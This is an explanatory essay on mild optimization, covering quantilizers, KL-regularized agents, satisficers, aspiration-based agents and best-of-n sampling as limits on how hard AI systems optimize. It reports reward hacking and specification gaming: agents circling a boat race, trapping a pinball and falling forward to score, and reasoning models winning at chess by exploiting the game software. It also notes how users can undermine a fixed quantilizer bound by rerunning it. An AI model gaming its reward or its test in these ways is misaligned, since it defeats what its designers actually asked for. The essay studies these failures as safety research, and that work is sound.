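The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal learner that considers every program that might describe the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program that fits the demonstrations has a counterpart that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then pursues high reward by any means. No past demonstration can distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's weight, however cautious the person was.

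More data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

For a single choice, a quantilizer is less likely to carry out a bad program's plan than an agent with a generous KL allowance. If the bad programs are 30 bits longer and have only the minimum weight, the model gives their plans a probability of about one in a billion, and a 0.01-quantilizer raises this to at most about one in 10 million. If they are only 10 bits longer, the model's probability is about one in 1,000 and the quantilizer's may be as high as 10 percent. Nobody knows which length difference is more realistic for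 a real neural network, which doesn't store a list of programs.

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the effect by fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to its base model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems at the time were too weak to show the full failure. The experiment supports part of the theory, but it doesn't test whether simple plans are also the ones that earn nearly maximal reward.

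Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictive model with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator wouldn't spread probability over everything it can't rule out, so a quantilizer built on it would have a base distribution γ much closer to what people really do. But it would interrupt people whenever something new happened. The ideal version requires too much computation to build, so they could not test it.

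## Do other forms of mild optimization work better at the limit?

Quantilization is one of several ways to make an agent search less hard. We can compare them using the exponential example, in which the limit is 5 and U equals the side effects, s. In that example, the 0.1-quantilizer lands within half a unit of the limit 4.4 percent of the time.

### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Capping the utility function doesn't make an agent a satisficer, since the car painter had a capped U and still kept trying to make success more certain. Suppose a plan with side effects s succeeds with probability 1 − e⁻ˢ. A maximizer then prefers s = 5, with a 0.993 chance of success, to s = 4, with a 0.982 chance. Arbital gives a more general version: if every plan has a better one that takes slightly more energy, the agent will use all the energy it can reach. Likewise, an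 agent whose chances always improve with side effects will use its whole allowance.

The designer could instead set a target for expected U. If the painter accepts any plan with an expected U of at least 0.95, seven of the ten plans in the earlier table qualify, including the road closure. Which plan it chooses then depends on how it searches. It closes the road 1.3 percent of the time if it draws plans from γ until one qualifies, and every time if it starts its search from the highest U. Arbital notes that a step that takes the top-ranked solution is often just as easy to add as one that takes a random good solution.

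Drawing from γ until a plan meets the target is the same as quantilizing, with q equal to the share of γ that qualifies, which is 0.75 here. The designer chooses a level of performance instead of q, so q can become tiny without anyone noticing. In the exponential example, raising the target from 2 to 4.5 lowers q from about 0.13 to 0.0044, and raises the chance that the agent lands in the last half unit before the limit from 3.4 percent to 100 percent.

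A designer might tell the satisficer to take the acceptable plan with the lowest measured impact. With a target of 2 and an accurate measure, it would stop at s = 2. But this agent fully minimizes measured impact, so it favors plans whose side effects the measure underestimates. With a target of 4, every acceptable plan that is measured accurately has a measured impact of at least 4, so the agent would choose the earlier plan with a measured impact of 3 and true side effects of 1,000.

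### Charging for departures from γ

A KL-regularized agent chooses its policy P to maximize

expected U − β × KL(P‖γ),

where β sets the price of departing from γ. Developers of language models use this rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that a learned reward model scores highly. The best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to γ(a)e^(U(a)/β), so a smaller β means harder optimization.

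The KL divergence is an average, so a large change to a rare event can cost very little. If the agent raises a plan's probability from p to α and scales down everything else evenly, the divergence is

α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to 1 percent requires a KL divergence from the base distribution of only about 0.08 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of about 2.3 nats, but it can make any plan at most 1/q, or 10, times as likely, so the same plan's probability stays at or below one in 100,000. An agent limited only by a total divergence of 2.3 nats could choose that plan about 20 percent of the time.

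Whether it does so depends on U. In the exponential example, a KL-regularized agent with β at about 0.78 has the same average U as the 0.1-quantilizer. Its average departure from γ is smaller, at about 1.5 nats. But it chooses plans in the last half unit before the limit 17 percent of the time and plans above 4 about 32 percent of the time, because it makes plans right at the limit about 54 times as likely as they are under γ.

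The KL penalty works better than quantilization when plans near the limit add only a little U, because the agent responds to how much U differs between plans, not just to their ranking. In the car-painting example with β = 0.01, the agent with the KL penalty closes the road about 3.5 percent of the time and has an expected U of 0.994. The 0.2-quantilizer closes it 5 percent of the time and has an expected U of 0.997.

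Diminishing returns also limit this agent's side effects, although they make no difference to a quantilizer. Under the exponential γ, each further unit of side effects lowers a plan's log-probability by 1, which affects the agent like an impact penalty of β per unit. With U = √s and β = 0.25, the agent's most likely level of side effects is 4, the same as a maximizer chose under a penalty of 0.25. The agent's penalty comes from how rarely people choose plans with more side effects, so it doesn't require an impact measure.

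### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can fail completely when U has rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write U as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have both arbitrarily high expected U and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. When V is light-tailed, such policies end up with no more true utility than the base policy.

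The policy in the proof gives outcomes above t a total probability of c/t, which adds roughly c to expected U. Suppose c = 10 and the base chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy raises that chance from one in a billion to 1 percent, and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1 million, the same gain in expected U requires a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the base chance were e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be near 10 nats at both values of t.

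When V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper bound, lowering β raises expected V without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the error X averages zero at every level of V. In one counterexample, V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and X is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where X has a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest values of U then come from mediocre options with large errors, so selecting for ever higher U brings expected V back to zero.

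Kwa and colleagues also analyse an agent that picks at random among outcomes with U above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed enough, expected V returns to its base level as the threshold rises. So a quantilizer with a very small q can also lose all its benefit.

The quantilizer's safety guarantee still holds for heavy-tailed harm, as long as the expected harm under γ is finite. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million probability under γ and causes a harm of one million, so it adds 1 to γ's expected harm. The 0.1-quantilizer can raise this to at most 10. An agent that diverged from γ by 2.3 nats to favor the plan would raise it to about 200,000.

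Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open-source reward models to look for heavy tails in practice. Most of the samples looked light-tailed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using their best find 1 percent of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, and they expect real errors to depend on true utility, which would violate the independence assumption.

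Bounding U prevents this failure, and the car painter's U is already bounded. But hidden harm may still be heavy-tailed, and bounding U can cause other problems. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would ignore huge losses if its designers clipped its profits to a fixed range. The experiment by Cohen and colleagues also showed that a KL-regularized agent can go wrong without heavy tails.

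### What does limiting optimizing power achieve?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as an agent's optimizing power grows without limit. In its model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then deploy it. With zero power, the agent leaves the probabilities of different world states unchanged. As its power grows, it concentrates probability on the states it values most. A proxy for human values is catastrophic if this concentration always drives expected human value to its minimum.

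Catastrophic proxies can provably pass strict tests. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, misjudging a single state is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. One example is a railway junction where the agent's scores match human values for the three safe settings but are highest for a crash. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test is, because the proxy can match human values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state. Even an agent that values everything people value can weigh those things badly, like a restaurant manager that gives up all customer satisfaction to serve more meals.

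These theorems show that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. They also apply only to unlimited power. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one way to limit power, but prove nothing about how quantilizers would perform.

In the railway example, the three safe settings are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to humans and the crash is worth 0, but the agent scores the crash at 1. One of the paper's optimizers multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes it a KL-regularized agent with β = 1/k. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the safe settings are equally likely.

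| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| k = 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 0.89 |
| k = 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

Moderate optimization helps here even though the proxy is catastrophic. But if all four states start out equally likely, the agent with k = 10 causes a crash 70 percent of the time. Limiting optimization power protects people only when the disaster is already rare under the base distribution.

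Researchers could also test how often the proxy is badly wrong on plans drawn from γ. A quantilizer would choose plans with these errors at most 1/q times as often as γ does, even if the proxy has a narrow spike.

### Setting q from the proxy's reliability

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes using a similar test to choose q. The agent first learns a probability distribution over what each plan's true utility might be. The designer then checks this distribution against human ratings of plans from γ that the agent didn't train on. The less probability the agent gave a plan's true utility, the higher the loss on that plan. With a margin for sampling error, the test gives an upper bound, B, on the average loss.

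Adding a constant C makes the loss nonnegative, so the 1/q bound applies. The adjusted loss averages at most (B + C)/q over the plans the agent chooses. The agent then considers every utility function that fits this bound and picks the distribution over plans with the best worst-case value. A more reliable proxy therefore justifies a smaller q.

When the designer knows only a bound k on the average absolute error in U, the best policy is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's bound, the best policy also excludes the highest-scoring plans when their estimated utility is too uncertain. This would keep the agent away from the impact limit if the uncertain plans were the ones near it.

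Under the simpler bound, reducing the average error k can bring the agent closer to the limit. In the exponential example, the guaranteed value, expected U minus k/q, is highest at q = 0.1 when k is about 0.081, and at q = 0.01 when k is about 0.0039. If q is set to maximize this value, reducing k by a factor of about 21 raises the chance of landing in the last half unit before the limit from 4.4 to 44 percent.

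Going closer to the limit is reasonable if k covers every error. Suppose catastrophe begins at 4 and causes a loss of 10 units of utility that U leaves out. Plans above 4 make up 1.2 percent of γ, so they alone add about 0.12 to k, and the best q is then about 0.14. But a sample of 100 plans would include only about one above 4, and might include none. A designer could then conclude that the proxy was very reliable and choose a q that makes a catastrophe likely.

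One commenter on the post pointed out that almost any way of restraining an agent, including the KL penalty, is optimal against some model of its errors, so the choice depends on which model fits the real problem. Gillen agreed, but argued that his bound is meaningful and that designers can determine it without guessing a number. Another commenter worried that designers would keep allowing slightly more optimization until it was too late. Gillen hoped that a q based on theory would be less tempting to change, though he accepts in the post that people will want to bypass the restriction.

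Alex Turner and Garrett Baker asked which base distribution and threshold a quantilizer should use. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* answers that the base distribution should imitate people, or at least contain plans whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that uncertainty about utility should set the threshold. The post also notes that the bound guarantees little in situations that never occur in the training data. A new way of approaching the impact limit could be such a situation.

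### Aiming at a target instead of exceeding it

A satisficer with a target of 3 can choose a plan that scores 5. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes an aspiration-based agent, which instead tries to make the expected total of some measure equal a chosen value. If U rises with side effects, such an agent has no incentive to cause more of them once its expected total is on target.

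At each step, the agent follows this procedure:

1. For each available action, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach.
2. It gives the action its own target, which is the value within that range closest to the current target.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
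5. After acting, it adjusts the target to fit the range of totals that remain possible.

In their shopping example, a robot aims for 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to a market that sells packs of three. If it picks these two actions as its candidates, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, which averages 2.5 apples. It could also take a bus that has only a two-thirds chance of reaching the market in time. If the bus arrives in time, the robot raises its target to 3.75 apples to make up for the trips that fail. The agent is certain to hit its target on average if its model of the world is correct and the target is achievable.

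An agent can meet a target average through extreme behaviour. A car painter that aims for an expected U of exactly 0.99 could paint the car with a brush in the garage, but it could also close the road 99 percent of the time and put off the job the rest of the time. Heitzig and colleagues give a similar warning about an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate. If it mixed the policies with the highest and lowest temperatures, it might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

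The choice of candidate actions therefore largely determines how close the agent gets to the limit. The table compares five agents in the exponential example, all with an average U of about 3.06. The last column shows how much more likely each agent can make a plan than it is under γ.

| Agent | Last half unit | Exceeds 4 | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 4.4% | 12% | 10 |
| KL charge, β ≈ 0.78 | 17% | 32% | 54 |
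| Aspiration, mixing s = 0 and s = 5 | 61% | 61% | No cap |
| Aspiration, one plan from γ on each side of the target | 6% | 17% | 25 |
| Aspiration, same but within 0.25 of the target | 0% | 0% | 96 |

The narrowest version never goes near the limit, so it is safe even if catastrophe begins at 4. But because it chooses from a small part of γ, it makes some plans 96 times as likely as people do. If a few of those plans have a hidden flaw unrelated to their side effects, it gives about as little protection as a 0.01-quantilizer. It is a good choice when the main worry is that the limit is in the wrong place. The designer also has to know what level of U is enough, because an agent that aims for a U of 4.8 will work close to the limit however it picks its candidates.

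*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several measures at once, which can include the probabilities of particular events. A designer could require at least a 95 percent chance of finishing the task and at most a 1 percent chance of ending up near the impact limit. The second requirement directly restricts boundary-seeking, and an agent that isn't maximizing has no general reason to use the whole 1 percent. The agent still relies on the impact measure and the world model to recognize which plans are near the limit.

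With d measures, the agent mixes up to d + 2 candidate actions. It can pick one of them freely, while the others bring the averages back to the target. The free choice can favour actions that resemble a default policy, or that avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues suggest making this choice at random, with safer actions more likely, because always choosing the action with the best safety score would bring back the problems of hard optimization.

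Their numerical tests mostly concern how much computation the method needs. In small random environments, the number of planning passes seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. Preliminary experiments also suggested that an agent with one measure could learn the method instead of calculating everything from a model. None of these tests included an impact limit.

The project also assumes that people write the core decision algorithm by hand. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Informal introduction* that this rules out a single neural network that learns its own way of making decisions. To use the method with a language model, a designer would need to separate the model's predictions from the rule that chooses actions, and make sure that the rule controlled what the agent did.

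## How much capability does mild optimization cost?

Each of these designs gets less proxy utility than a maximizer, and the size of the loss depends mostly on how common good plans are under γ. The car painter loses almost nothing by quantilizing, because people already know several reliable ways to paint a car. The loss is larger when people rarely succeed at the task.

### What does a smaller q buy?

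Suppose U has a normal distribution under γ, the familiar bell curve. A q-quantilizer's average U is then

φ(z)/q

standard deviations above the average under γ. Here z is the score, in standard deviations, that a fraction q of plans exceed, and φ is the standard normal density. For q = 0.1, z is about 1.28 and φ(z) about 0.175, so the average is about 1.75.

The table also shows the gain for two other distributions of U. All gains are in standard deviations above the average under γ.

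| q | Bound on hidden cost, relative to γ | Gain if U is normal | Gain if U is exponential | Gain if U is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 | 2.30 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 | 4.61 | 1.71 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 | 6.91 | 1.73 |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the bound on hidden cost tenfold, but the gain in expected U depends on how U is distributed under γ. If U is normal, the first cut raises expected U by 1.75 standard deviations, the second by 0.91 and the third by 0.70. If U is uniform, which might suit a task with a ceiling, the 0.1-quantilizer already achieves 90 percent of the possible gain, so there is little reason to lower q further. If U is exponential, every cut adds 2.3 standard deviations. A designer can roughly estimate the shape of the distribution by scoring a sample of plans from γ, which requires only U.

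A maximizer that picks the best of a million plans with normally distributed values gains about 4.9 standard deviations on average. The 0.1-quantilizer gets a little over a third of that, and the 0.001-quantilizer gets about 70 percent. Best-of-n sampling has the same bound on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n but gains slightly less, averaging 1.54 standard deviations for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

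### Tasks that need a rare plan

The 1/q bound limits good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose one in a million plans drawn from γ would cure a disease, and U ranks all such plans at the top. A 0.01-quantilizer then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a cure on each attempt. Raising that to an even chance requires a q of two in a million, which lets the agent make any plan up to 500,000 times as likely as it is under γ.

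Whether that is acceptable depends on how rare disasters are compared with successes. Let p be the base probability of a plan that succeeds and d the base probability of a disaster. To succeed with probability s, the designer needs q = p/s, and the bound on the chance of a disaster becomes

s × d/p.

If disasters have a base probability of one in a billion, the agent with an even chance of finding a cure has at most a one in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster. The bound rises to 50 percent if disasters are as common as cures. The same formula limits the chance that the agent picks a plan just below the impact limit. When q is small enough for the agent to succeed at a hard task, the bound helps only if such plans are much rarer under γ than successful ones.

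A hard task can also change which kinds of plans succeed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites tests in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often won by exploiting flaws in the software that ran the game. If almost no legal line of play beats the engine, most winning plans involve cheating, and a quantilizer with a q small enough to win will usually cheat too.

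According to Marklund and colleagues, the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do. Quantilizing sacrifices the most capability on these tasks, because plans that nobody knows how to make are very rare in a distribution based on human behavior.

Improving γ can help more than lowering q. If a more capable base model raised the share of plans that cure the disease to one in a thousand, an even chance of a cure would require only q = 0.002, for a factor of 1/q = 500. But the designer would have to trust the new model as much as the old one. The better model would also need less sampling, because an agent that draws plans until it finds one in the top fraction q needs 1/q draws on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a generative model is probably uncompetitive with using a bigger model and training it for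 longer.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with very few bits?

One objection to quantilizing is that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that can send only log₂(1/q) bits of output. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and picking out the top fraction q of a distribution takes log₂(1/q) bits. This is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 6.6 for q = 0.01 and 10 for q = 0.001.

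In the first half of the argument, a maximizer can send n bits, so it can name at most 2ⁿ plans. If γ gives each of these plans a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c, then a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) does at least as well as the maximizer, because every plan in its top fraction is at least as good as the best plan the maximizer can name.

For the other half, suppose the maximizer and whoever carries out its plans share a long list of plans drawn at random from γ. If we take a few times 2ⁿ plans from the start of the list, at least one is almost certainly in the top 2^−n of the distribution. The maximizer can specify that plan's position on the list with a few more than n bits.

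A 10-bit maximizer and a 0.001-quantilizer get roughly the same U. Few people would trust a superintelligent maximizer just because it could send only 10 bits, so a critic can ask why anyone should trust the quantilizer.

The reply is that the equivalence applies to U but not to harm, which depends on the options the bits select from. A single bit is enough for a disaster if one of the two options is to launch a missile, while 10 bits of selection among ordinary ways to paint a car can do little damage. The base distribution determines what the options are.

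To have the same guarantee as the quantilizer, the restricted maximizer also needs a fresh list of plans for each choice. With a fixed list, it may take the same flawed plan every time. If the designer draws 1,024 new plans for each choice, the agent is doing best-of-1,024 sampling, so no plan becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as under γ.

For realistic values of q, the constant c also matters and can make the equivalence very loose. If translating between the two agents takes 20 extra bits, a 0.01-quantilizer corresponds to a maximizer with almost 27 bits, enough to specify about 100 million plans.

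The objection is right about how much capability quantilization gives up. A 0.001-quantilizer adds only 10 bits of selection to its base distribution γ, so any other skill it has must already be in γ.

### Experiments with corrupted rewards

A lower U isn't always a real loss, because some of a maximizer's score may come from errors in U. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, using agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

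Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. This differs from a q-quantilizer in using a fixed score as the cut-off and giving every state the same base probability. If a share c of the states is corrupt and the threshold is 1 − √c, then the agent's average true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls short of the best possible by at most

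1 − (1 − √c)².

With 0.1 percent of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents can lose almost everything under the same conditions. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that good states are plentiful, with at least half of them worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. Everitt and colleagues have a version without these assumptions, but its guarantee may be much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

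They tested the simpler idea in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that mostly takes the action it expects to be best, and the softmax version chooses more randomly.

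| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers lost little or no observed reward compared with Q-learning. They averaged between 0.84 and 0.98, while Q-learning averaged about 0.92 and spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers' true reward varied a lot between runs, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile gets no true reward for the rest of the run.

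With one goal tile, all three thresholds allow the same tiles, so an even draw should give an average of about 0.45 at each one. The actual averages were puzzlingly lower, especially at the two higher thresholds. With two and four goal tiles, the results are close to the averages expected from an even draw, 0.6 and 0.72. The grid has too few good tiles to satisfy the theorem's assumption, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test the bound.

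Making an agent sometimes act at random isn't enough to keep it out of corrupt states. Suppose one action out of 100 leads to a good state, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. The agent will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas an agent that picks at random between the two states will end up in the good one half the time.

In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, an agent scored about 20 percent more by going in circles and hitting the same targets than by winning the race. They estimate that a quantilizer would have to give up only about 20 percent of the observed reward to choose among many winning strategies.

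### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with human demonstrations. In each one, he gave the agent a misleading proxy and measured its performance by a different score.

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
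| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared these agents with one that imitated all the demonstrations and one that used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers every time.

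The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q were only slightly better. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. This was surprising in Video Pinball because it is the only game where the proxy never underestimates performance, and so the only one where Carey's theory gives a guarantee.

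Carey notes that his agents only approximate quantilizers, since they learn from a sample of γ and imitate it imperfectly. Too little data may be part of the problem. The top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with about 38 demonstrations for Hopper. Training on the top fraction q discards most of the data, so a small q can reduce capability even when the proxy is good.

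### When does more sampling make best-of-n worse?

Best-of-n sampling is subject to the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many candidate answers is likely to be one whose proxy score is too high.

For example, suppose all answers are ranked by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Also suppose that an answer's true value equals its rank up to 0.95 but is zero above that, because the proxy is completely wrong about the 5 percent of answers it scores highest. A random answer has an average true value of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62, the highest average for any n, and best-of-50 lowers it to 0.07. A quantilizer's average peaks at 0.69 when q = 0.31 and is zero when q = 0.05.

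Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n grows, the expected true reward either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. They treat true reward as a bounded function of an answer's rank under the proxy. So if true reward rises and then starts to fall, a designer has no reason to try a larger n in the hope of a second peak.

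They also propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the peak. The designer collects answers with both proxy scores and true scores, the latter perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. HedgeTune then calculates how the expected true reward changes with n and finds the value of n where the rate of change is zero.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and chooses among them at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. Another option is best-of-Poisson, in which the number of candidates is random. Khalaf and colleagues show that it comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between proxy reward and KL divergence. But it does slightly worse than best-of-n and quantilization when they are compared at the same 1/q bound. With an average of 10 candidates, it has the same bound as best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer, but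 it beats a fresh draw from γ about 90 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for best-of-10 and 95 percent for the quantilizer.

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and another model score them. They defined the true reward to match the proxy except near the top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, the true reward rose and then collapsed. When the reversal affected only the top 5 percent of responses, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

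The second experiment was more realistic. The true reward came from an established reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxies were much smaller models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its comparisons. In some cases, Khalaf and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They used each proxy to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward again rose and then fell, and tuning avoided the fall. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, it was best to ignore the proxy and sample from the base model.

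This method reduces the capability lost to mild optimization, because the designer doesn't have to guess how much selection is useful. It is less suited to preventing rare disasters. If one answer in 100,000 is disastrous, a calibration set of 5,000 answers has about a 95 percent chance of containing none. HedgeTune could then select n = 1,000, which may raise the chance of a disaster to 1 percent. Since it maximizes average true reward on a bounded scale, it could select an n with that risk even if the calibration set included a disastrous answer.

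None of these experiments measured how close an agent came to an impact limit. The 2026 robot tests described earlier, in which a softened choice among candidate movements raised the rate of safe task completion, are more relevant because they counted safety violations. But that count doesn't show how close the robot came to a violation in the other runs. To test whether an agent pushes side effects up to a limit, an experiment would need an explicit limit, an impact score for each plan and several values of q.

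### Can a restricted agent still be useful?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that the right restriction on capability can make an agent useful. The proof starts with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences, such as the policy of an untrained robot that falls over.

The agent is KL-regularized, and its base distribution is a random choice among the uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues call the weight on proxy reward "optimization pressure". They prove that however few bits of information the designer provides about human preferences, there is some proxy and some positive pressure with which the agent does better, on average, than the uninformed policies. The result requires only that these policies sometimes differ in true value.

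Under very light optimization pressure, the change in expected true value is proportional to the covariance between the policies' proxy scores and their true values. This covariance can be positive even for a crude proxy, in which case a slight shift towards higher scores helps. As the pressure grows, the agent concentrates on policies with extreme scores, where the covariance may be negative. Khalaf and colleagues find that true reward under soft best-of-n peaks where a covariance of this kind reaches zero.

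The theorem guarantees only that a useful combination of proxy and pressure exists. It doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find that combination. It covers only KL-regularized agents, but a similar result seems likely for quantilizers, because setting q just below 1 removes only the lowest-scoring plans, which helps whenever those plans are worse than average.

Marklund and colleagues mention keeping a trained policy close to a base policy and stopping training early as common ways to restrict capability. They acknowledge that both limit the value an AI can produce, and call reducing the risk without this sacrifice an important open problem. They suggest continuing to update the proxy, U, while the agent works. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This would sacrifice less capability because a given amount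 of optimization would do less harm with a better U.

### The pressure to lower q

A developer who watches only U sees steady improvement as q falls, as in the car-painting example, and safety tests may not reveal the extra risk. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of one in a million and ranks at the top by U, and the developer runs 1,000 tests at each value of q.

| q | Gain if U is normal | Risk per choice | Chance that testing reveals a disaster |
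|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the agent clearly better and ten times as dangerous, and there is a 90 percent chance that tests at the new setting reveal nothing wrong. A company would find it hard to keep q at 0.1 once a competitor had lowered it. If U is normally distributed, the temptation weakens as q falls because each tenfold cut gains less than the one before, but if U is exponentially distributed, the gains don't shrink.

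Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't find out in advance where optimization becomes harmful. Frontier companies also have strong reasons to keep optimizing, because more autonomous systems have economic, scientific and military potential. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a principled limit on optimization, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's size.

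Maier and colleagues base their case partly on the claim that optimization eventually becomes harmful by default. They call this claim plausible, and the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. If they are right that nobody can locate the point where optimization becomes harmful, that is a good reason to limit it, but it also makes the limit hard to choose. A quantilizer with a fixed q at least has a limit that is easy to state and check.

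Users and developers can undermine even a fixed q. A user who runs a 0.1-quantilizer ten times and keeps the highest-scoring plan can make a plan up to 100 times as likely as it is under γ, the same bound as for a 0.01-quantilizer. A developer can keep q the same but replace γ with a more powerful model, which carries the same risks as prompting a model to write as an unusually capable person.

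## Does the protection survive many choices in a row?

The 1/q bound covers a single draw from the base distribution γ. A user who reruns a 0.1-quantilizer and keeps the best plan weakens this guarantee without changing q, and the same can happen without any interference when the agent makes many choices. If the agent makes a separate draw for each choice, and the harm depends on how the choices combine, the whole run can be far more dangerous than the bound suggests. MIRI's summary of Jessica Taylor's work mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

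Current agents make very long runs of choices. A language model chooses its output one token at a time, and in the *Agent in a Bottle* tests (2026), many agents used up a budget of 5 million tokens.

### Separate draws and joint draws

Taylor's example has two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its utility. The base distribution γ is uniform. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes the games together ranks every pair of numbers by its sum and draws from the top eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

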